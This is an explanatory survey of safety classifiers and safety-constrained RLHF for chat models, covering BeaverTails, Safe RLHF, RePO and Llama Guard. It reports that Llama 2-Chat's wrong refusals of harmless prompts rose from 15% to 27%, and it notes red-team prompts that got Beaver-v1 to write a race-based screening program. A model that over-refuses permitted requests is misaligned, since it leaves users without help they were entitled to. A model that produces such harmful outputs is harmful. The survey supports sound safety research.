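| What the application does | Safe answers shown | Unsafe answers shown | No answer |
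|---|---|---|---|
| shows everything | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| blocks rejected answers | 570 | 40 | 390 |
| draws again until accepted | 934 | 66 | 0 |

Drawing again gives 364 more people a safe answer but exposes 26 more to an unsafe one. For many applications this would be a good trade.

Generating new answers until the classifier accepts one becomes a bad strategy on prompts that nearly always produce unsafe answers. If 95% of answers are unsafe and the application uses the same classifier, two thirds of the accepted answers will be unsafe. An application that generates one answer, and blocks it if the classifier rejects it, shows an unsafe answer 9.5% of the time. One that tries up to five times shows an unsafe answer 36% of the time. A limit of two or three tries would reduce this risk.

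The figures assume that the classifier's errors are independent across draws. They also don't measure how good the safe answers are. Nonsense is risk-neutral, so Beaver-Dam-7B should accept a nonsensical answer, and the application will then stop drawing. A helpfulness score could catch such an answer.

### Criticisms and the group's replies

Alpaca-7B, a weak chat model even in 2023, generated all the answers in BeaverTails, at a temperature that sometimes produced gibberish. A classifier trained on these answers may do worse on the fluent and evasive ones that stronger models write. Ji and colleagues said they planned to use a wider range of models.

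*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a second dataset from the same group, with answers from three chat models. For variety, the group generated one answer at normal settings and ten more at a higher temperature, then removed garbled text and kept good answers that differed from each other. They report 32% less garbled or unclear content than in BeaverTails. But all three chat models belong to the Llama family, have 7 or 8 billion parameters and learned from the same 52,000 examples. The group chose small models so that researchers could train them on a single machine, which is reasonable, but the doubt about stronger models remains.

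The annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which the researchers acknowledged in 2023 when they planned to recruit more widely through online platforms. For the second dataset, they used a team of over 28 annotators together with AI labelling. This made the labels more consistent, but consistent labels don't necessarily reflect a range of views. More varied annotators might not have changed the labels much, because the researchers wrote the rules. The BeaverTails instructions list "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations" in the same category as arson and rape. A classifier trained on these labels may flag an answer that encourages someone to join a peaceful march, which many developers would not want.

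The 14 categories overlap. Hate speech and discrimination often occur together, with a correlation of 0.41, and the violence category includes so much non-violent crime that it correlates with non-violent unethical behaviour. Child abuse and animal abuse have few examples. The overlap has little effect on the overall label, since one category is enough to make a pair unsafe, but it makes the classifier less useful to a developer who wants different rules for different harms. The second dataset has 19 categories, and they still overlap, with a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime.

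The 2024 audit of Anthropic's preference data by Chehbouni and colleagues also covered BeaverTails. They found that 19% of its harmless answers were unhelpful, meaning they were harmless only because the chat model had failed. Among the harmless answers in Anthropic's data, the share was 79%, so BeaverTails looks far better.

The 19% is a rough estimate because it comes from a small language model, which Chehbouni and colleagues trained on their hand-made labels for Anthropic's data and then applied to BeaverTails. When tested on Anthropic's data, the model identified 79% of unhelpful answers but only 52% of acceptable ones. Even if the true share is half as large, a classifier trained on the BeaverTails safety labels learns that unhelpful answers are safe. They are safe by the dataset's definition, so the safety label needs a helpfulness score beside it.

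Chehbouni and colleagues also report that 55% of answers were harmless and 45% harmful, whereas Ji and colleagues report 44.64% safe and 55.36% unsafe. The simplest explanation is that the audit swapped the two numbers. But its figure for harmful answers refers to "the preferred options", so it may count only the answer that annotators ranked as more harmless in each comparison. Safe answers always rank above unsafe ones, so they would be more common among the preferred answers than in the whole dataset. Between 45% and 69% of preferred answers would be safe, depending on how often both answers to a prompt have the same label, and 55% is within that range. For the dataset as a whole, the figures from Ji and colleagues are the right ones.

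### Beaver-Guard-V, with severity levels and images

A safe-or-unsafe label doesn't distinguish advice on cheating in an exam from advice on building a bomb. The 2024 dataset therefore divides unsafe pairs into three levels. Minor harm affects individuals briefly, and they recover without help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals or the authorities to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. The classifier the group trained on these labels separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy on the group's own data, but it was worse at grading severity. It recognised 85% of moderate pairs, 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones.

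*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to chat models that accept images. A harmless question such as "How do I make this?" becomes dangerous if the picture shows a pipe bomb. The group collected images for 20 kinds of harm through the search engine Yandex and had a model write eight prompts for each image. The chat model Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to these prompts 3.6% of the time without the images and 27.6% of the time with them.

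Annotators tended to notice different things in an image, which made plain safe-or-unsafe labels inconsistent. The group introduced severity levels partly to reduce this problem, scoring answers from −3 for the most harmful to 3 for refusals that warn the user and explain why. A bare refusal gets only 0 or 1, so answers also earn credit for guidance.

The group trained a classifier, Beaver-Guard-V, on these data. The table compares two versions of it with Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's classifier for text and images, on the group's own test set.

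| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 64% | 84% | 71% |
| Beaver-Guard-V, safe or unsafe | 78% | 93% | 47% |
| Beaver-Guard-V, with severity levels | 85% | 87% | 20% |

The classifier flags 47% of the harmless pairs, although Ji and colleagues call this false positive rate low. The version with severity levels cuts the rate to 20% but misses 13% of unsafe pairs instead of 7%. Beaver-Guard-V was also about 20 percentage points more accurate than Meta's classifier on two test sets from other researchers, so its lead does not depend only on the group's own labels.

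The group also tested multi-round rejection sampling. Up to five rounds of filtering and regeneration improved the chat models' safety by an average of 40.9%, and each increase in the number of rounds lowered the share of successful attacks.

This is consistent with the earlier example, in which the share of unsafe answers stayed at 6.6%, if the application shows its last draw when it runs out of rounds, even if the classifier would reject it. One round of filtering would then lower the share of unsafe answers from 40% to 19.6%, two would lower it to 11.6% and five to 6.9%. Further rounds would bring it closer to 6.6% but never below.

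A false positive rate of 20% would be hard to accept in an application that blocks flagged answers. If 5,000 of 1,000,000 answers were harmful, Beaver-Guard-V would flag 4,350 of them along with 199,000 harmless ones. If the application generated a new answer instead of blocking the flagged one, about a fifth of its users would have to wait for a second answer.

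## Safe RLHF and Llama 2-Chat, training with separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores

Drawing a new answer when the first is bad protects the user, but it doesn't stop the chat model from writing bad answers. The Peking University group behind BeaverTails therefore also used the dataset's labels and rankings to train the chat model itself. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method with two scorers, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and adjusts the weight between their scores during training. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had released a few months earlier, also learned from two scorers, but a fixed rule decided which one to use for each answer.

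### How one preference mixes two judgements

In ordinary RLHF, an annotator picks the better of two answers overall. If one answer does more of what the user asked but is harmful, and the other is less useful but safe, the annotator has to weigh helpfulness against harm.

Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, while answer B scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harm, where a negative harm score means safe. If an annotator multiplies harm by a weight $w$ and subtracts the result from helpfulness, A is worth $3 - 2w$ and B is worth $1 + w$. An annotator with a weight of 0.5 prefers A, by 2 to 1.5, and one with a weight of 1 prefers B, by 2 to 1. The two annotators agree on how helpful and how harmful each answer is, but their recorded preferences differ. A reward model trained on those preferences learns a blend of their weights that nobody chose, and a developer who wants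 a different weight needs new data.

Dai and colleagues had annotators relabel the answers from their first round of training with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other on 61.65% of these comparisons, against 69.00% for helpfulness alone and 66.53% for safety alone. With the single preference, the researchers' agreement with the annotators fell from at least 90% to below 80%.

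The drop in agreement with the researchers is the stronger evidence, because separating the questions doesn't always make annotators agree more with each other. The larger BeaverTails release used separate rankings, and its annotators agreed with each other about as much as those who gave a single preference here.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

Safe RLHF builds both scorers from LLaMA-7B, replacing the model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model $R$ then learns from the helpfulness rankings with the usual pairwise loss.

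This loss leaves the zero point arbitrary, which does no damage for helpfulness because training only needs to know which answers are better. A limit on harm needs a number that means "safe enough". The cost model $C$ therefore learns from the safety labels as well as the harmlessness rankings. Write $y_+$ for the more harmful of two answers and $y_-$ for the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The loss is

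$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_+) - C(x,y_-)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_+ C(x,y_+)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_- C(x,y_-)\big)$$

The first term is the pairwise loss, which puts the two answers in order. The other two, the sign terms, are small when harmful answers have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. If the model gives a harmful answer a cost of 2 and a harmless one a cost of −1, the three terms are about 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which add up to 0.49. If both costs rise by 5, the first term doesn't change, since the difference is still 3, but the harmless answer now has a cost of 4 and its sign term rises to 4.02. The total loss rises to about 4.07, so training pushes the costs back down until zero separates the two kinds of answer.

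Dai and colleagues show that the sign terms are equivalent to ordinary pairwise comparisons. They imagine an answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labeling an answer $y$ "harmful" means that it is more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(C(x,y) - 0)$ under the pairwise formula. Labeling it "harmless" means the reverse, which has probability $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Nobody needs to write such a borderline answer, because the formula uses only its cost.

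When both answers are harmful, the sign terms push both costs above zero, and the ranking still shows which is worse. The cost model therefore gives more information than a yes-or-no classifier.

### Maximising reward under a limit on cost

Dai and colleagues start from a strict goal: the chat model should earn as much reward as possible, and every answer it might write should have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so they replace the strict condition with one on the average:

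$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the chat model's parameters, and the averages run over the training prompts and the answers the chat model writes to them. The constant $d$ sets the limit on the average cost, so with $d = 3$ the average cost has to be −3 or lower.

Write $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the average cost plus $d$, so that a positive $J_C$ means the chat model exceeds the limit. The Lagrangian method, a standard way of handling such limits, turns the problem into

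$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm is penalized. If the chat model exceeds the harm limit, the inner maximization increases $\lambda$ without bound, so the penalty outweighs any reward. If the model stays below the limit, the maximum is at $\lambda = 0$ and the penalty disappears, which leaves the original problem.

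In practice the two sides take turns. The training procedure updates the chat model for the current multiplier, then moves the multiplier according to recent costs:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)$$

The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it moves. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and an average cost 2 above the limit, one step raises the multiplier to about 1.02. The same excess moves a small multiplier less, so one close to zero takes a long time to rise again. Because each batch gives a noisy estimate, Safe RLHF uses a moving average of the costs.

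For a single answer, the chat model's training signal is in effect $R - \lambda C$. This is the annotator's calculation from before, with the multiplier in place of the private weight. Take answer A with reward 3 and cost 2, and answer B with reward 1 and cost −1:

| Multiplier | A: $3 - 2\lambda$ | B: $1 + \lambda$ | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | neither |
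| 1 | 1 | 2 | B |

Suppose the limit is zero, the multiplier starts at 0.5 and the chat model always writes A. The average cost is 2, so the multiplier rises, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ it passes 2/3 after about 25 steps. Training then favours B. Once B is common enough to bring the average cost below zero, the multiplier falls again.

Training settles around a balance in which the chat model still writes A, the harmful answer, a third of the time. If the model writes A in a share $p$ of cases, the average cost is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, which stays within the limit as long as $p$ is at most one third. Since A earns more reward, the best solution to the constrained problem uses the largest share allowed. Lowering the limit to −1 would remove A entirely.

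The group also divides the training signal by $1 + \lambda$, so the weights on reward and cost always add up to 1. At a multiplier of 4, the reward counts for 20% and the cost for 80%. Without the division, a high multiplier would also make the chat model change in larger steps. Ordinary RLHF penalises a chat model for drifting from its starting point, and Safe RLHF charges half of this penalty to each score. If $D$ is the drift and $\beta$ its coefficient, then

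$$\frac{(R - \tfrac{\beta}{2}D) - \lambda(C + \tfrac{\beta}{2}D)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}D$$

so the penalty for drift is the same whatever the multiplier.

### Three rounds of training

The Safe RLHF researchers started with Alpaca-7B and ran the whole procedure three times, producing the chat models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current chat model wrote three to six answers to each prompt, and annotators labelled and ranked them. Ranking six answers to one prompt gives 15 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then trained a new reward model and a new cost model before training the chat model.

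The first round used mainly prompts from public safety datasets. Most of these soon stopped provoking harmful answers, so before each later round the researchers tried to provoke the latest chat model themselves and added the prompts that worked. Some prompts asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Another asked for a Python program that decides from a person's race whether they are a good government official, and Beaver-v1 wrote it. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined, suggested a small knife or a semiautomatic gun, then declined again. Dai and colleagues regard such half-refusals as an intermediate stage in learning to be both helpful and harmless. Beaver-v3 refused both requests.

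| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier's learning rate $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reward model, pairs in the right order | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model, pairs in the right order | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, safety labels matched | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

The cost model became much worse at separating safe from unsafe answers after the first round, probably because the remaining unsafe answers were harder to recognise. The later data came from safer chat models and from prompts that researchers had designed to draw unsafe answers from them. In the later rounds, about one label in seven was wrong by the annotators' standard, and training can exploit such errors.

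Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers on the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the chat models' answers in pairs, and the group converted the outcomes into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The table shows how much higher Beaver-v3 scored than Alpaca-7B and the win rate that gap implies on the usual Elo scale.

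| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | +364 (89% of wins) | +238 (80%) |
| GPT-4 | +245 (80%) | +268 (82%) |

The gain in helpfulness is surprising, because many of the evaluation prompts are harmful requests, which Beaver-v3 refuses. The BeaverTails instructions tell annotators to disregard law and morality, so a refusal should rank below an answer that complies. Perhaps the judges gave credit for the guidance in Beaver-v3's refusals. The published ones are often around a hundred words long and suggest where to find help, whereas Alpaca-7B's answers in BeaverTails average 61 words. The gain could also come mostly from harmless prompts, but Dai and colleagues don't report those separately, so we also can't tell how often Beaver-v3 refuses them.

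GPT-4's two judgements were not fully separate either. Its instructions for scoring harmlessness included giving higher scores to answers that follow the user's instructions, and required already safe answers to offer more helpful information where possible. A chat model can therefore gain harmlessness points from GPT-4 by being more useful.

### Adaptive and fixed multipliers

A simpler method fixes the weight $\nu$ in advance and trains on $R - \nu C$. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 and below improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did.

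A practical advantage of Safe RLHF is that the developer sets a limit on harm and training finds the weight. It is less clear why this should also produce a better chat model than any of the fixed weights tested. In the example with A and B, a fixed weight of 2/3 makes the two answers equally attractive, as does the adaptive multiplier when it settles at 2/3. The adaptive multiplier may help because it can be high while the chat model is unsafe and low afterwards. It is also possible that a fixed weight between the ones tested, such as 1.5, would have done as well.

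An earlier experiment from the same group favoured the fixed weight. In the first BeaverTails preprint, from July 2023, Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for one pass over the data with each method and measured the results with their own reward and cost models:

| Chat model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | −17.50 | 1.04 |
| Fixed multiplier of 1 | −8.44 | −0.80 |
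| Adaptive multiplier | −24.93 | −10.25 |

The adaptive method cut cost far more than the fixed multiplier did, but it left the chat model less helpful than before training. The fixed multiplier improved both scores. If the limit on average cost was zero, as in the first round of Safe RLHF, the fixed multiplier did better, since it met the limit with a reward 16 points higher. The adaptive result is better only if cost is given more than about 1.7 times the weight of reward. Ji and colleagues don't give the limit they used, so it may have been much lower than zero. Training may also have ended before the multiplier had fallen and the chat model had recovered its helpfulness.

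The preprint is also inconsistent. Its appendix charts the scores before and after training with the safety constraint, and according to the accompanying text, cost went down and reward went up. The later version of the paper keeps this claim but drops the table of averages. Instead, Ji and colleagues report that GPT-4 preferred the trained chat model to Alpaca-7B 85.57% of the time for helpfulness and 82.57% for harmlessness.

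Neither version explains the discrepancy. The change from average scores to win rates could account for part of it, because a few answers with extremely low rewards can lower the average even when most answers improve. That wouldn't explain why the preprint's reward charts disagree with its table. The appendix text uses the term "red-team prompts" for cost and "user prompts" for reward, so the charts may show reward on a gentler set of prompts than the table does. This can't be checked without the answers themselves. The later result deserves more weight, since it doesn't rely on the scorers used in training and agrees with the human evaluation of the three Beaver models. Still, limiting harm can reduce helpfulness below its starting level, as it does in the table.

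### Classifiers and single preferences as substitutes

The later version of the BeaverTails paper also tests what happens without a cost model or without separate preferences. GPT-4 compared each trained chat model with Alpaca-7B:

| Training signal | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and cost model (Safe RLHF) | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Reward model and the highest of 14 harm probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
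| Reward model and the mean of 14 harm probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| Single overall preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Anthropic's preference data | 64.93% | 66.21% |

In the second and third rows, 14 yes-or-no classifiers, one for each harm category, replace the cost model. The mean does worse than the maximum because harm in one category is enough to make an answer unsafe. If an answer has a probability of 1 for animal abuse and 0 for every other category, the maximum is 1 but the mean is only 0.07. Dai and colleagues likewise found that a safety classifier's raw output improved harmlessness much less than the cost model did.

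The rankings are a plausible reason for the cost model's lead. When a chat model's answer goes from extremely harmful to slightly harmful, a confident classifier gives both versions nearly the same score, so training barely rewards the improvement. But the comparison isn't quite even. A probability is never negative, so its average couldn't meet a limit of zero, and Ji and colleagues don't report what limit they set for the classifiers.

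The group ran a larger comparison of single and separate preferences for its second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues trained the three chat models that had written the dataset's answers (Alpaca 1, 2 and 3) and report how often each beat its untrained self:

| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate: helpfulness / harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF, single | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
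| Alpaca 1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Separate preferences did better than a single preference on every measure, by three to six percentage points for helpfulness and by up to six for harmlessness, though the harmlessness difference on Alpaca 1 was only 0.4 points. The table compares two complete methods, a single preference with ordinary RLHF and separate preferences with Safe RLHF, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the data alone.

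Training on a single preference with the new dataset beat training on separate preferences with BeaverTails in all six comparisons, by as much as 25 points for Alpaca 2's harmlessness. The new dataset has cleaner answers and more consistent labels, so better data may matter more than a second score for a developer with a limited budget.

### Llama 2-Chat's switching rule

Meta's Llama 2-Chat avoids the question of how to weigh the two scores by using only one of them for each answer. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe two reward models, one trained mainly on comparisons of helpfulness and the other mainly on comparisons of safety. Both give higher numbers to better answers, so the safety score $R_s$ runs in the opposite direction to a cost. The reward for an answer is

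$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_h$ is the helpfulness score. The tag marks prompts that Meta's annotators wrote to provoke unsafe answers. Training then rescales the result and subtracts a penalty for drift, as in ordinary RLHF.

The question about the neighbour's barking dog shows what the tag does. The scores in this table are invented.

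| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward without tag | Reward with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a log and go to the council | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Hide a sleeping pill in a sausage | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Without the tag, the advice about the log scores by far the highest, and the refusal scores almost as low as the drugged sausage answer. With the tag, the refusal scores highest. The rule therefore protects helpfulness on ordinary prompts, but on provocative ones it rewards usefulness only as far as the safety score does.

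The low threshold of 0.15 limits how often the safety score replaces the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, it gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so most answers below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of unsafe answers scored above it. On an untagged prompt, training would reward those answers for being helpful. Safe RLHF avoids this gap by subtracting the cost from the reward for every answer, though underestimating the cost has a similar effect.

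Dai and colleagues argue that methods that weight the two scores by hand, in which they include Llama 2's, are hard to adapt quickly to new uses. To make Llama 2-Chat safer, a developer would have to choose a new threshold, tag more prompts or add more safety data, and then test how much safer each change made the model. With Safe RLHF, the developer can lower the cost limit, although what a cost of −3 means also depends on the cost model.

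Touvron and colleagues at Meta tested the effect of adding safety data by training versions of the chat model with anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples, while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed. As the safety data increased, the safety scores rose and the worst answers became much rarer, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. They suggest that helpfulness held steady because they already had plenty of helpfulness data.

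The average helpfulness score hides a rise in wrong refusals. After training with all the safety data, Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in a helpfulness set. But on 210 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to look dangerous, wrong refusals rose from 15% to 27%. Such prompts are too rare in ordinary use to affect the average. The helpfulness score also comes from Meta's own reward model, which can miss a decline that people would notice.

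### What a limit on the average allows

In the example with answers A and B, the best chat model under Safe RLHF's limit wrote the harmful answer a third of the time. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Very safe answers to some prompts make up for unsafe answers to others. In their example, a chat model's answers to two prompts get harmfulness scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its answers are unsafe.

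Lowering the limit on average cost helps less than it seems to. The later rounds of Safe RLHF set the limit at −3. If no cost could fall below −10, the chat model could meet that limit with just under 70% of its answers slightly above zero and the rest at −10. The limit would also encourage more caution than users need on easy prompts, since the low costs there offset harm on hard ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a chat model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer. Their own method, RePO, replaces the cost with its positive part, which is the cost itself when an answer is unsafe and zero when it is safe:

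$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \beta D + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big]$$

The last average can be zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so safe answers can't compensate for unsafe ones. This restores the strict condition that Dai and colleagues had given up as too difficult. In each training step, RePO sorts the answers by the sign of their cost, then trains on reward alone for the safe ones and on reward minus the weighted cost for the unsafe ones. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers even for the chat model that already met the average limit.

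RePO sets a strict goal but can't guarantee that training reaches it. As long as any unsafe answer remains, the average of the positive parts is above zero, so a multiplier updated from that average keeps rising. If some prompts nearly always lead to harmful answers, the weight on cost could grow until helpfulness on those prompts hardly counts. RePO also treats an answer as unsafe only if the cost model gives it a positive number. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds matched only 85.83% of safety labels, so a chat model could still write harmful answers even if none of its answers had a positive cost.

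Safe RLHF did much better than its limit requires, with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's answers labelled harmful. Adding new attacks in each round probably helped, because it kept difficult prompts in the average. But the method doesn't guarantee such a result.

Another weakness is that training only estimates the average cost from a sample. To address this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train the chat model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its cost, then test it on held-out data. The chat model passes only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. The developer chooses the acceptable probability of passing an unsafe chat model.

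Suppose the average cost in the test is −0.5, with a standard deviation of 5. With 100 answers, the 95% upper bound is about 0.3, so the chat model fails a limit of zero. With 400 answers and the same average, the bound is about −0.1 and the model passes. The guarantee reduces the risk that a model passes because of a lucky sample, but it still applies only to the average, so the chat model with costs of −10 and 5 would almost certainly pass a large enough test.

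Saglam and Kalogerias's 2026 method corrects answers as they are generated, using a search guided by OpenAI's moderation score, and leaves the chat model's parameters frozen. The search works on one prompt at a time, so a safe answer to one user can't offset a harmful answer to another. The developer needs no preference data and can switch to a different moderation classifier without retraining.

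But the search makes the user wait, and it uses only a harm score, with no counterpart to the reward model. An empty answer can therefore pass as easily as a useful one. Adding a helpfulness score to the search would again require choosing a weight or a limit, this time for every prompt.

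## Llama Guard and WildGuard, from harm labels to harm and refusal labels

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, also scores only harm. It is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Given a list of harm categories and a conversation, it labels the text "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the category of any unsafe text. Developers can change the list without retraining the model. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released WildGuard, which labels refusals as well as harm. Developers can use the refusal label to count how often a chat model refuses harmless requests, but it doesn't identify unhelpful answers that aren't refusals.

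### One exchange through Llama Guard

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that moderation services such as OpenAI's and Perspective apply fixed rules and don't distinguish users' questions from chatbots' answers. In their example, a user asks a harmless question, "How do you buy a tiger in America?", and the chatbot encourages a crime by replying, "Go to the zoo, steal one."

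To check the answer, the application gives Llama Guard an input with four parts:

| Part | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Task | check the chatbot's messages for unsafe content |
| Categories | O1 violence and hate, O2 sexual content, O3 criminal planning, and so on, each with a description of what is and isn't acceptable |
| Conversation | the question about the tiger and the answer |
| Output format | "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the second |

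For the answer, the model outputs "unsafe", then "O3". The same model can also check the question. The application only changes the input, naming the user instead of the chatbot in the task and leaving out the answer. The model then outputs "safe".

"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the probability that the first output token is "unsafe" can serve as a score, much as the probability of "Yes" does in *ShieldGemma*.

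### Training the model to follow the list

Meta took the first prompt from each of Anthropic's red-team conversations and had one of its Llama models write a mix of cooperative answers and refusals. Meta's in-house red team then labelled every prompt and every answer. This gave 13,997 examples, of which Meta used three quarters for training and the rest for testing.

The labels mark 6,769 prompts and 7,447 answers as unsafe, so at least 678 examples combine a safe prompt with an unsafe answer, as in the exchange about the tiger. Some categories have very few examples. Suicide and self-harm accounts for only 89 of the prompts, compared with 3,915 for criminal planning.

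To teach the model to apply only the categories in its input, Meta altered the training examples. In some, it removed random categories that the text didn't violate and kept the label. In others, it removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". So if the list has no entry for criminal planning, the advice to steal a tiger should count as safe. Meta also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise that O3 means criminal planning.

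A developer can delete a category, rewrite its description or add a new one. The input can also include two to four examples for each category, some of them harmless texts that look harmful. A bank that wants its chatbot to refuse questions about football could try adding a category for off-topic questions. Together's moderation model would need new training data to do the same.

The evidence that Llama Guard follows a new list of categories is fairly weak. On OpenAI's public test set, Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and examples. Replacing the list raised the score by only 0.01. The two lists overlap a lot, so a classifier that ignored the new one would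 still have done well. A better test would use a list that forbids something Meta's list allows.

The other way to adapt Llama Guard is to train it further. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned it on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from users of a public chatbot. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

### The original results

The first results compare Llama Guard with the two services that also gave scores:

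| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's, prompts | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's data is partly due to the data's use of Meta's own harm categories, which neither competing service could take as input. OpenAI's service, for example, still had no category for drugs, and it scored 0.085 on drug-related prompts against Llama Guard's 0.944. The differences are small on the two outside test sets, which contain only prompts. All the evidence of how well Llama Guard classifies answers therefore came from data that Meta had labelled itself.

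At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard caught 86.7% of the harmful answers in Meta's test set with a precision of 90%. Inan and colleagues don't report the false positive rate, but these figures imply that Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless answers if 53% of the test answers are harmful, as in the full dataset. The harmless answers all came from conversations that people started to provoke harmful answers, so the false positive rate is probably lower in ordinary use.

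### Versions 2 to 4

Meta has replaced Llama Guard with a new version three times. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) traces the categories in versions 2 and 3 to a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks.

| Version | Base model | Parameters | Harm categories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6, written by Meta | no |
| 2 | Llama 3 | 8 billion | from the MLCommons list | no |
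| 3 | Llama 3.1 for the 8-billion version | 1, 8 or 11 billion | 14 for text, 13 in the image version | 11-billion version only |
| 4 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down | 12 billion | 14 | yes, several per prompt |

The details of Llama Guard 2 come from OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*, and those of Llama Guard 3 come from Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* and *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*. Llama Guard 3 added support for eight languages, and its score is still the probability of the first token.

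Meta built version 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a much larger chat model. Some of Scout's layers contain one block of parameters that every token uses and sixteen that the model selects from. Meta deleted the sixteen and kept the shared block, which left a model that fits on one graphics processor. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still listed version 4 as the latest in March 2026, and the *Llama Guard* page in the documentation of Mozilla's AI company mentioned no later version in August.

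According to the Hugging Face model card *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English answers in Meta's tests and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Version 3 caught 65% and wrongly flagged 14%. In seven other languages, version 4 caught only 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. The gain over version 3 may not hold on other datasets, since Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TRACE* that the 8-billion-parameter version 3 had a higher F1 than version 4 on both prompts and answers.

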